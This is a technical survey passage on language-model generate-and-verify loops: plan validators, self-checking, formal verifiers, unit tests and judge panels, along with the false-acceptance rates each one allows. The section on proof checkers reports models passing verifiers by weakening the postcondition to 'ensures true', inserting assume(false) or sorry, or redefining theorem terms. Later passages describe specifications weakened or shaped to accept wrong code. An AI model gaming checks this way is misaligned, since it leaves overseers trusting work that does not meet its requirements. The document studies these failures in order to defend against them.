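Some requests have no solution, and a validator can't establish this because it only checks plans. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals. The model labeled 27 impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. VAL would reject those 54 plans, but the loop would then use up its remaining attempts. In a version with scrambled names, the model also labeled 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible. A system should therefore report a label of "impossible" as unverified.

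### A model as its own checker

Many tasks have no validator, so developers often ask the model to check its own work. Stechly and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 100 tasks in each of four domains. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that connected points have different colours. The other two domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names.

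GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, the next prompt included its criticism and all earlier attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a sound program, which was VAL for the two planning domains. They varied how much the program reported about each error. In one version, they repeated the original prompt until the program accepted an answer.

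| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4 as its own checker | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Sound checker, 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Sound checker, reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
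| Sound checker, reports first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, reports all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |

Self-checking lowered the success rate in every domain except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the rate fell because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, so the loop discarded them and often ended with a worse one. When the researchers tested GPT-4's judgement separately, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

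False acceptance was a larger problem in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted 17 of 45 faulty plans that it had written. Forty of the 45 plans contained a step that could not be carried out, and GPT-4 did not correctly explain the error in any of those 40. A loop that uses this checker cannot guarantee a valid plan, even though it succeeded more often than a single attempt.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step while checking raised the loop's success rate from 3% to 32% in Game of 24, but did not help in graph colouring or Blocksworld. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are probably much better checkers. But a model's verdict is not a proof, so a developer who relies on it has at most a statistical guarantee.

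### Separating the validator, the feedback and the extra attempts

The table separates three possible causes of improvement. Extra attempts alone did almost nothing, since taking the most common of 15 answers was about as good as taking one. Combining extra attempts with a sound checker raised the success rate in every domain, for example from 40% to 68% in Blocksworld. Feedback describing the first error raised the Blocksworld rate further, to 87%. In the other domains, feedback changed the result by at most ten points compared with 15 fresh attempts, a difference that could be chance with only 100 tasks.

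Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. This fits three of the domains but understates the value of feedback in Blocksworld, where even 25 fresh attempts per task solved only 72% of tasks. Fifteen fresh attempts left 32 tasks unsolved, far more than would be expected if every task had a 40% chance of success on each attempt, so GPT-4 must have had little chance of solving many of them from the original prompt. Feedback about the first error reduced the number unsolved to 13.

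The same reasoning applies to the o1 results. For a given average acceptance rate, fresh attempts answer the most requests when all requests are equally hard. o1-mini's acceptance rate on travel requests was 1.7%, so ten fresh attempts could answer about 15% of them at most, but the loop answered 41%. Even if the true acceptance rate was 5%, the limit would be 40%, so the later prompts must have made success more likely. For o1-preview, the limit is 65%, which the loop matched. Because travel requests vary in difficulty, fresh attempts would probably have fallen short of that limit, so feedback probably helped there too. For GPT-4o, the limit is 58% and the loop reached only 24%, which doesn't show whether feedback helped.

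Giving the model some detail about what is wrong with its output seems to matter more than how much detail it gets. In tests on scheduling meetings with GPT-4o-mini, Gundawar and colleagues found that a bare rejection worked less well than a list of objections, but the first objection alone worked about as well as the full list. Showing the model up to about ten of its earlier failed plans also helped, whether or not the prompt included the objections to them. For large JSON schemas, too, an error message helped more than a fresh retry.

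A controller can also change the data in the prompt in response to an objection. If a critic rejected a room, for example because of its minimum stay, the researchers deleted that room from later prompts so that the model couldn't choose it again. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on travel requests from 21% to 36%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 12.2% to 12.7%.

Feedback changes the prompt, so it also changes which valid plans the loop returns. This matters little if any valid plan will do, as in these tests, but it could matter for a service meant to offer varied itineraries.

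### Errors in the formal model

One objection to the framework is that somebody has to write the formal model of the task, and that model may be wrong or incomplete. For example, the rejected Myrtle Beach itinerary used a room called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute", although Pratt Institute is in New York. The critics flagged the minimum stay but not the location, apparently because the benchmark's data places the room in Myrtle Beach. An itinerary with a longer stay in the same room could have passed.

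The travel study also shows that missing critics can lead to false acceptances. With only the commonsense critics, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced plans that passed all the commonsense checks for 30 of the 180 requests. Only five of its plans also satisfied the hard constraints, so at least 25 of the 30 were false acceptances. Even the full set of critics leaves out much that travellers care about. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) notes that the evaluation used simplified requests without rich real-world preferences.

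A faulty checker can also reject valid plans. The benchmark for meeting times originally accepted only one answer per task, although some tasks had several valid ones. Gundawar and colleagues had to correct it before using it as a critic.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a returned plan is correct only according to the domain model the critics use. But they argue that experts need to write this model only once per domain, and that a language model can suggest actions, preconditions and effects for them to review. Users can also work with the language model to complete a vague request before planning starts. After that, no human has to inspect each attempt.

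There is some evidence that this saves work. In the travel study, GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that matched the existing ones after small corrections, such as fixing function calls. But the researchers already had working critics to compare them with, which a developer in a new domain wouldn't have. This evidence therefore shows that a formal model can take less work to write, but not that it will be right. Formal specifications of programs have the same problem.

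Letting the language model describe each task adds another source of error. In *SokoBench* (2026), the model translates a Sokoban puzzle into PDDL and a conventional planner solves it. Humans wrote and verified the rules of the game, and a program checks that the model's description is well formed. But a well-formed description can still put a box on the wrong square, in which case the planner solves the wrong puzzle.

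If a complete and correct formal model exists, a conventional planner may be a better choice than a language model. The planner Fast Downward solved 600 out of 600 small Blocksworld tasks, taking 0.12 seconds on average. Given one attempt at each task, o1-preview solved 97.8% and took about 40 seconds per task. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that planners are far more efficient on problems they can solve, but argue that the loop is useful for problems that no planner can fully represent, because each critic can check a different part of the plan. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can only confirm that they have no objection from their own perspective. A plan that passes such a review can still fail in a way that no critic checks.

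On difficult PDDL tasks, it may be best to use both a language model and a conventional planner. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, while the conventional planner that performed best overall solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. Choosing the better of the two in each domain would solve 279 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. VAL can check the plans from both.

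## Programs checked by a formal verifier

A plan validator simulates one sequence of actions from one starting situation. A program usually has to work on far more inputs than anyone could simulate, so a program verifier searches for a proof that covers all of them. In a sampling loop, a language model writes a program, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the model writes another with the error messages in its prompt.

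### What a verifier proves

The following method finds the largest number in a list. Its language, Dafny, has a built-in verifier.

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
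  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition on the input, which here is that the list is not empty. The `ensures` lines are postconditions on the output, which here are that the result m is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it. Under the standard definition, given in *VerusEval* (2026), a proof establishes that the output meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition and on which the program stops. Dafny also requires a proof that the program stops.

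Dafny cannot run the loop on every possible list, so it relies on invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The last invariant is that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers. This holds at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first number. Each pass replaces m if the next number is larger, so the invariant stays true. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, and the invariant becomes the last postcondition. Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a case in which the formula fails.

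The model usually has to write the invariants as well as the code. Without the last invariant, the method would still work, but Dafny would reject it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025) found that language models easily write implementations but struggle with the proofs. Many rejected programs may therefore be correct.

The solver can also run out of time, which shows neither that the program is correct nor that it is faulty. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a Dafny loop with five rounds and a 30-second limit on each verifier call. A longer limit would help with some programs but not all, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification.

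Some tools search only up to a fixed depth. A bounded model checker such as ESBMC, which checks C programs, may unroll a loop ten times and look for a violation. If it finds none, the program could still have a bug that appears only on the eleventh pass. To cover runs of any length, the tool also has to prove that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it holds at the next step. This method is called k-induction.

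### Proof checkers as sound checkers

Verifiers are the closest thing to sound checkers available for programs, but they check only the specification in the file they receive. A model that can edit the whole file can make the task trivial. Bursuc and colleagues had to block answers that changed the postcondition to `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. They also blocked `assume(false)`, from which a verifier can derive anything, and `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof in the proof assistant Lean.

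Lean checks every step of a proof with a small program called the kernel. But in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) warns that a model can redefine a term used in the theorem. If "greatest element" is redefined to mean only "element", the theorem reads the same, but its proof has to show much less.

A sound checker therefore also has to confirm that the specification is unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. In Lwin's experiments, Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 software proof tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 under a stricter rule on assumptions. Some proofs used existing lemmas (auxiliary theorems) that relied on `sorry` or on other assumptions the stricter rule forbids.

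### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, give a theorem about how long a loop between a model and a verifier takes. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and passing the SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a success moves the program to the next stage. After a failure, the model tries the same stage again, and the program never returns to an earlier one.

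The number of attempts at one stage then follows the geometric law for independent retries, with a mean of 1/δ. Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, and for any δ above zero the run finishes with probability one. If the stages have different success rates, the mean is

1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + 1/δ₃ + 1/δ₄

and 4/δ is an upper bound on it only if δ is the lowest of the four rates. Suppose three stages succeed 90% of the time and the invariant stage succeeds 5% of the time. The mean is 23.3 attempts, but putting the average rate into 4/δ gives only 5.8.

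With δ = 0.3 at every stage, the mean is 13.3 attempts. A run is unfinished after k attempts if at most three of them succeeded, which has probability

P(T > k) = (1 − δ)^k + k·δ(1 − δ)^(k−1) + C(k,2)·δ²(1 − δ)^(k−2) + C(k,3)·δ³(1 − δ)^(k−3)

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of k. For k = 20, the four terms are 0.0008, 0.0068, 0.0278 and 0.0716, which add up to about 10.7%.

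| Attempts allowed | Runs unfinished at δ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | 42% |
| 20 | 10.7% |
| 30 | 0.9% |
| 39 | 0.08% |

If a developer treated 4/δ as a cutoff and stopped each run after 13 attempts, 42% of runs would not finish. Allowing 30 attempts gives a run a 99% chance of finishing.

Dantas and colleagues also give a formula for the chance of a long run, but it wrongly multiplies (1 − δ)^k by a constant. The last term of the exact formula contains C(k,3), which grows roughly as k³, so no constant is large enough for every k. For 20 attempts at δ = 0.3, their formula gives about 1%, a tenth of the true figure. The true chance still shrinks almost exponentially, but a time limit based on their formula would be too short.

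### What the 90,000 trials tested

The paper's abstract reports "an extensive empirical campaign" of more than 90,000 trials in which every run reached verification. The methods section shows that the trials used neither a language model nor a verifier. In each trial, a program added four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution. It ran 10,000 trials for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. The trials took about 0.10 seconds of processor time in total.

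The averages came within 0.6% of 4/δ, as they should when the program draws from the distribution the theorem assumes. The 100% success rate was also predictable, because a run counted as successful if it took at most 1,000 attempts, and even at δ = 0.1 the chance of needing more is practically zero. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic of the assumed chain but provide no evidence that language models behave like it. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real models are future work.

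In the 4/δ theorem, δ is the chance that the next attempt at a task succeeds, after any number of failures at that task. The paper supports its range of δ with published success rates, such as 0.479 for Baldur, a system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle. The paper's table lists this as a single-attempt rate, but Baldur made 64 attempts per theorem to reach it. Even a true first-attempt rate would be an average over easy and hard tasks, not the chance of success on a particular task after earlier attempts have failed.

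The ban on moving back causes another problem. If the model writes a faulty program that compiles, no invariant can prove the program correct, so the chance of passing the later stages is zero until the model rewrites the code. In the experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, the model could change the implementation at every round. This avoids the problem, but it means the experiments don't match the four-stage chain.

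Failures may also make later attempts less likely to succeed. Adnan (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, reports that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Part of this may be because models fix the easy bugs first, which leaves the hard ones. But if the decline also happens within a single task, the guarantee of eventual success can fail. Suppose the chance at each stage starts at 0.3 and halves after every failure. The probability of never passing one stage is then

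0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × … ≈ 0.51

and only about 6% of runs ever pass all four.

Dantas and colleagues propose to handle drifting success rates by monitoring the share of recent attempts that succeeded. If it falls below 0.3, the system clears the conversation or raises the temperature. Adnan's results support clearing the conversation, since starting over restored some of the lost effectiveness. But Dantas and colleagues did not test their proposal, and a fresh start restores only the success rate of the original prompt, which may be close to zero for a hard task.

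The monitor also has to estimate δ from few attempts. If the true rate is 0.5 and the window is five attempts, it would raise a false alarm 19% of the time. A window long enough to avoid this would usually cover several tasks, and averaging over them could hide a task that the model cannot solve.

### Success rates in real loops

In practice, loops with verifiers succeed far more often than a year or two ago, but many still leave tasks unsolved. Two of the results in the table come from *AxDafny*, by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), and *P³* (2026), which describes how to plan a program and its proof together. Verus verifies programs written in Rust.

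| Task | Model | Budget per task | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program and proof in Dafny (Bursuc and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 attempts | 67.5% |
| Program and proof in Verus (Bursuc and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 5 attempts | 30.9% |
| Program and proof in Lean (Bursuc and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 5 attempts | 17.9% |
| Program and proof in Lean (*P³*) | Claude Opus 4.7 | $30 and 3 hours | 74.6% |
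| Missing proof hints in Dafny (Breen and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 attempts | 92.7% |
| Software proofs in Lean (Lwin) | GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 8 samples, 3 compilations each | 93% |

The rows cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the verifiers or the models. Bursuc and colleagues also report 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, but these higher figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. A developer who runs one model should expect the lower figures.

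The Dafny tasks, like the JSON schemas, vary in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the missing hints at the first attempt in 68.5% of the 782 tasks, but 57 were still unsolved after the full budget, even though the model received error messages and notes on its earlier attempts. If every task had a 68.5% chance of being solved at every attempt, five attempts would leave only two or three unsolved.

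Most of the gain in that test came in the first five rounds. Gains continued for more rounds when the model had to write whole programs for competition problems. One attempt with GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of these problems, while the AxDafny loop solved 56.4% overall but only 28% of the hardest group. *WybeCoder* (2026), which tested Lean-based verification, found no plateau as budgets grew by several orders of magnitude. The point at which further attempts stop helping therefore depends on the task and the system.

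Success also depends on how much of the proof the model receives. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes proof tasks from real Verus projects and supplies the lemmas that each proof needs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of these tasks at an average cost of $13.65. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed the lemmas step by step, turning each proof into a series of increasingly difficult levels. With $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol solved the hardest level for 52 of 60 proofs.

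That is a strong result, but the failures were concentrated in the proofs with the most levels. Counting every level equally, GPT-6 Sol solved only 35% of the levels more often than not. A developer starting a new project has no existing lemmas to supply, so a benchmark that includes them probably overstates the success rate that developer would see.

### Verified programs that are wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its formal specification, but that specification may not express what the developer wants. For example, the `Max` method needs both of its postconditions. Without `m in a`, it could return the sum of the absolute values of all the numbers, which is at least as large as each of them. If `m in a` were the only postcondition, the method could always return the first number.

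*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case. The specification for finding a maximum requires only a non-negative result, and the program returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Dafny correctly verifies the program against that specification, so the loop returns the program.

A precondition can be wrong too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a method that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for this method, and a Java verifier accepted it. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", so the proof did not cover them. For a lowercase letter, the postcondition required only that the output be a capital letter, so a method that turned "c" into "Q" would also have met it.

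Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that uses Dafny as a step in writing Python programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's outputs on a standard set of programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted outputs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the program returned the right result.

Their own system required each program to refer to a separate specification, which a language model also wrote. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Some of these failures could come from faulty tests or the translation into Rust, but weak specifications are a likely cause.

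A loop in which the model writes both the program and the specification can favour weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy. Suppose that on a hard task the model writes a correct program with an adequate specification 1% of the time, and a wrong program with a specification weak enough to accept it 5% of the time. A loop with 50 attempts then returns a program 95% of the time, and five out of six returned programs are wrong.

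Locking the specification before the loop starts removes this incentive, provided that the specification comes from the requirements rather than the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when the code is wrong, a model may write a specification that repeats the code's mistake, so the program passes verification. More advanced prompts did not fully solve the problem.

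Specifications written by people can also contain errors. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean programming tasks with human-written reference specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. These errors explain many of the models' apparent failures. The systems tested succeeded on at most 59 of the 161 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but on 75% to 96% of the tasks whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound.

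A developer can test a specification by checking whether it accepts known correct outputs and rejects known wrong ones. For the list [5, 3, 7], the weak specification of a maximum accepts both 7 and 0, so testing it with the wrong output 0 exposes the fault. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which covers 110 programs, reports that such tests reliably exposed faulty specifications even when the program had passed verification. Tests are weaker evidence than a proof because they cover only some inputs, but they can reveal errors in the specification that a proof would not detect.

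Even a specification that correctly describes the output may leave out other requirements. Breen and colleagues translated 127 verified Dafny solutions to easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran them on the original tests. None gave a wrong answer, but 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. The specifications did not cover speed or memory, and the translation probably slowed the programs further.

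## Code checked by unit tests

Most software has no formal specification to verify it against, so developers test it instead. A unit test runs a piece of code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Code that passes a hundred tests works on those hundred inputs but may fail on others, so a test suite, unlike a sound proof checker, can accept wrong code.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give a small example. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list, and a model called CodeGen-6B wrote this function:

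```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The function cuts every number down to a whole number, so 2.7 comes back as 2. The task's own tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed. A sampling loop that used those tests as its checker would return the function.

### How likely accepted code is to be correct

Let p now be the chance that one sample is correct, rather than the chance that it passes the checker. Let t be the chance that correct code passes the tests and f the chance that wrong code passes. A sample is correct and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted code that is correct is therefore

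pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the tests pass all correct code and 2% of wrong code, so t = 1 and f = 0.02. If the model writes correct code 5% of the time, the share of passing programs that are correct is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.019), or 72%. If it writes correct code only 0.5% of the time, the share is 20% with the same tests. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 50 here, so odds of 1 to 199 rise only to about 1 to 4.

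As in any loop of independent attempts, allowing more of them does not raise the share. If s is the chance pt + (1 − p)f that a sample passes, a loop of K attempts returns correct code with probability

(pt / s) · [1 − (1 − s)^K]

and the second factor is the delivery probability. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that draws all K samples and picks one of the accepted ones at random.

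| Chance that a sample is correct | Attempts allowed | Returns correct code | Returns wrong code | Abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10 | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 4.5% | 17.8% | 77.7% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 18.5% | 73.5% | 8.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 86.7% | 13.3% |

In the last row, the model cannot solve the task at all, yet the loop still returns a program 87% of the time when allowed a hundred attempts. With a sound checker, the loop would abstain every time. So a high delivery rate is not evidence that a loop with tests is working.

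### Original tests and extended tests

To measure false acceptance, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that other researchers had already extended with many more tests per task. They counted a program as falsely accepted if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For HumanEval, they used at least 200 programs per task from each model, including 1,000 from a weak model called Command Light. For MBPP, they used 50 per task from each model. After they removed tasks with faulty tests, 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks remained.

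Weaker models had a larger share of their accepted programs fail the extended tests. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because its accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong. Compared with correct programs, wrong programs that passed the original tests also more often broke instructions about naming, line length and comments, which no test measured.

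Stroebl and colleagues point out that if the extended tests miss some bugs, the true share of wrong code is even higher. But the extended tests can also be too strict. One task doesn't specify what to do with an empty list. The extended tests require the program to return an empty list, so a program that raises an error fails, though a developer might have accepted either.

### Why accuracy falls as attempts increase

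Across many tasks, the share of accepted code that is correct falls as K grows. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, with a low p, so code that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and the model solves them 13% of the time. All correct programs pass the tests, as do a quarter of wrong ones. The table is calculated from these figures.

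| Attempts allowed | Correct share of code accepted at the last attempt | Tasks with correct code | Tasks with wrong code | Tasks with no code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 42% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 37% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |

Increasing the number of attempts from one to ten produces correct code for another 15.5% of the tasks and wrong code for another 17%. The share of returned code that is correct falls from 84% to 72%.

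Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*, where experts re-checked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get an answer accepted, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Some of the answers judged wrong probably had the right final number but faulty reasoning, which matters more for choosing training data, as Rao and colleagues were doing, than for a user who needs only the number. Two language models given the same task found only a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts.

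A developer can use this pattern by logging the attempt on which each program passed, then reviewing code that passed on the eighth attempt more carefully than code that passed on the first.

### The optimal number of attempts

In practice, a hidden bug can do far more harm than a missing answer. If wrong code were no worse than no code, extra attempts would have no downside except the computing they use. To account for the harm from wrong code, Stroebl and colleagues valued each correct program at 1, each wrong program at −c, and each abstention at 0. They tried c = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the HumanEval samples, shuffling the order of the samples 1,000 times to average out luck.

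The best K was often below ten, even when computing was treated as free. At c = 4, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When c was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model. For some models, including Code Llama, accuracy fell only slowly as K increased, so the best K was much higher when the penalty for wrong code was low. The researchers could not explain why accuracy fell more slowly for these models.

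An accepted program is worth having on average if its chance of being correct exceeds a break-even point of c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1, 80% for c = 4 and 89% for c = 8. For a single input with a known p, this chance is the same at every attempt, so the developer should either keep sampling or never start. Across a mix of tasks, the chance drops with each attempt, and the developer should stop when it falls below the break-even point. In the Llama example, the optimum is two attempts for c = 1, one for c = 2 or c = 4, and none for c = 8.

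The right c depends on the application, and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate it for any real product. A script that a programmer will read before running might have a c below 1. For code that handles passwords, c could be in the hundreds, in which case no K would be acceptable with tests this weak.

### A better model with the same tests

Iyengar studied how to divide a fixed budget between models, samples and checks. His method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task whose correctness is already known. It uses these to estimate how p, t and f vary between tasks, then chooses the combination with the highest predicted success. He tested it on other researchers' published data, covering seven benchmarks and 26 models. For competition programming, he ran 80,403 programs against both the tests that contestants can see and the full set of tests, using the first as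 the checker and the second as the truth.

On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. On competition programming, SPLIT fell 0.62 points short and the strongest-model rule fell 0.94 points short, a difference that could be due to chance.

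Iyengar counts abstentions and wrong answers equally as failures, so more attempts never lower the success rate. His results therefore don't contradict the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that the best number of attempts is small. A developer who considers wrong code worse than no code would have to penalize wrong code more heavily than abstentions before using SPLIT to choose K.

The paper also reports that f rises when the model improves and the tests stay the same. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. The increase was close to steady across 17 models. This is probably because a weak model's mistakes tend to be crude enough for almost any test to expose, while a strong model is more likely to fail on a rare input that the tests leave out.

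Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but he measures the share of wrong programs that pass (f), which rises with the model's ability, while they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls. Both can be true at once. Suppose a weak model is correct 10% of the time with f = 0.015, and a strong one is correct 90% of the time with f = 0.31. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Iyengar's HumanEval programs come from the earlier study's published data, so they are not independent evidence. The strongest of the 17 models is GPT-4o, from 2024.

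The rise in f matters most on tasks that the better model still cannot solve. Five attempts at such a task return wrong code 7% of the time when f = 0.015 and 84% of the time when f = 0.31. A limit on attempts that was safe with the old model may be unsafe with the new one, so the developer should measure f again whenever the model changes.

Checkers that give a score are easier to adjust than unit tests. Iyengar studied 19 reward models, trained to score answers, on mathematics problems. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from its 8-billion-parameter version. When he reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared. Unit tests have no passing score to reset, so the developer has to write better tests.

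### Panels of model judges

When code has no tests, developers often ask another language model to judge it. A model can judge its own work poorly, as GPT-4 did with its own plans, so a natural next step is to use a panel of models from different companies. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of the panel would rarely accept a wrong program.

Measurements on other kinds of task suggest that judges share many of their mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight judge models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made mistakes independently at that rate, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

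Adding more judges then helps little. One randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while a majority of nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The ratio t/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, so nine calls gave no better protection than one. In general, a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it raises f by a larger factor than t. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, most wrong answers were rejected by most judges, so the vote helped. It cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

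A common way to express shared mistakes is the effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0 the result is n, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. However many judges a developer adds, it stays below 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. The correct label was the majority view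 of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Newer models still share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven strong and weak models provided as much as 3.8, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three). A developer choosing a panel therefore has to consider accuracy as well as independence.

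None of these experiments had judges review code, where judges may share more or fewer mistakes than they did in the experiments. A developer can check by giving the panel a set of programs known to be wrong and counting how many every judge accepts.

### Reducing false acceptances

Better tests lower f. If f falls from 0.02 to 0.002 in the earlier example, the share of accepted code that is correct rises from 20% to 72% at p = 0.005, and the chance of accepting wrong code within a hundred attempts at an impossible task falls from 87% to 18%. But any f above zero still lets some wrong code through, and better tests don't improve the model's ability to solve the task. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this second limit. Its best policy for detecting and retrying doubtful answers raised accuracy on 1,319 questions only from 27.8% to 29.0%, which could be chance. A retry can fix a wrong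 answer, but it can also break a correct one that the detector flagged by mistake.

New tests can also contain errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in one test suite for coding models. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. With a sound checker, false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. If the tests also accept wrong code, false rejections also lower the share of accepted programs that are correct, because that share depends on t/f. If the better tests above rejected half of all correct programs, the share would drop from 72% to 56%.

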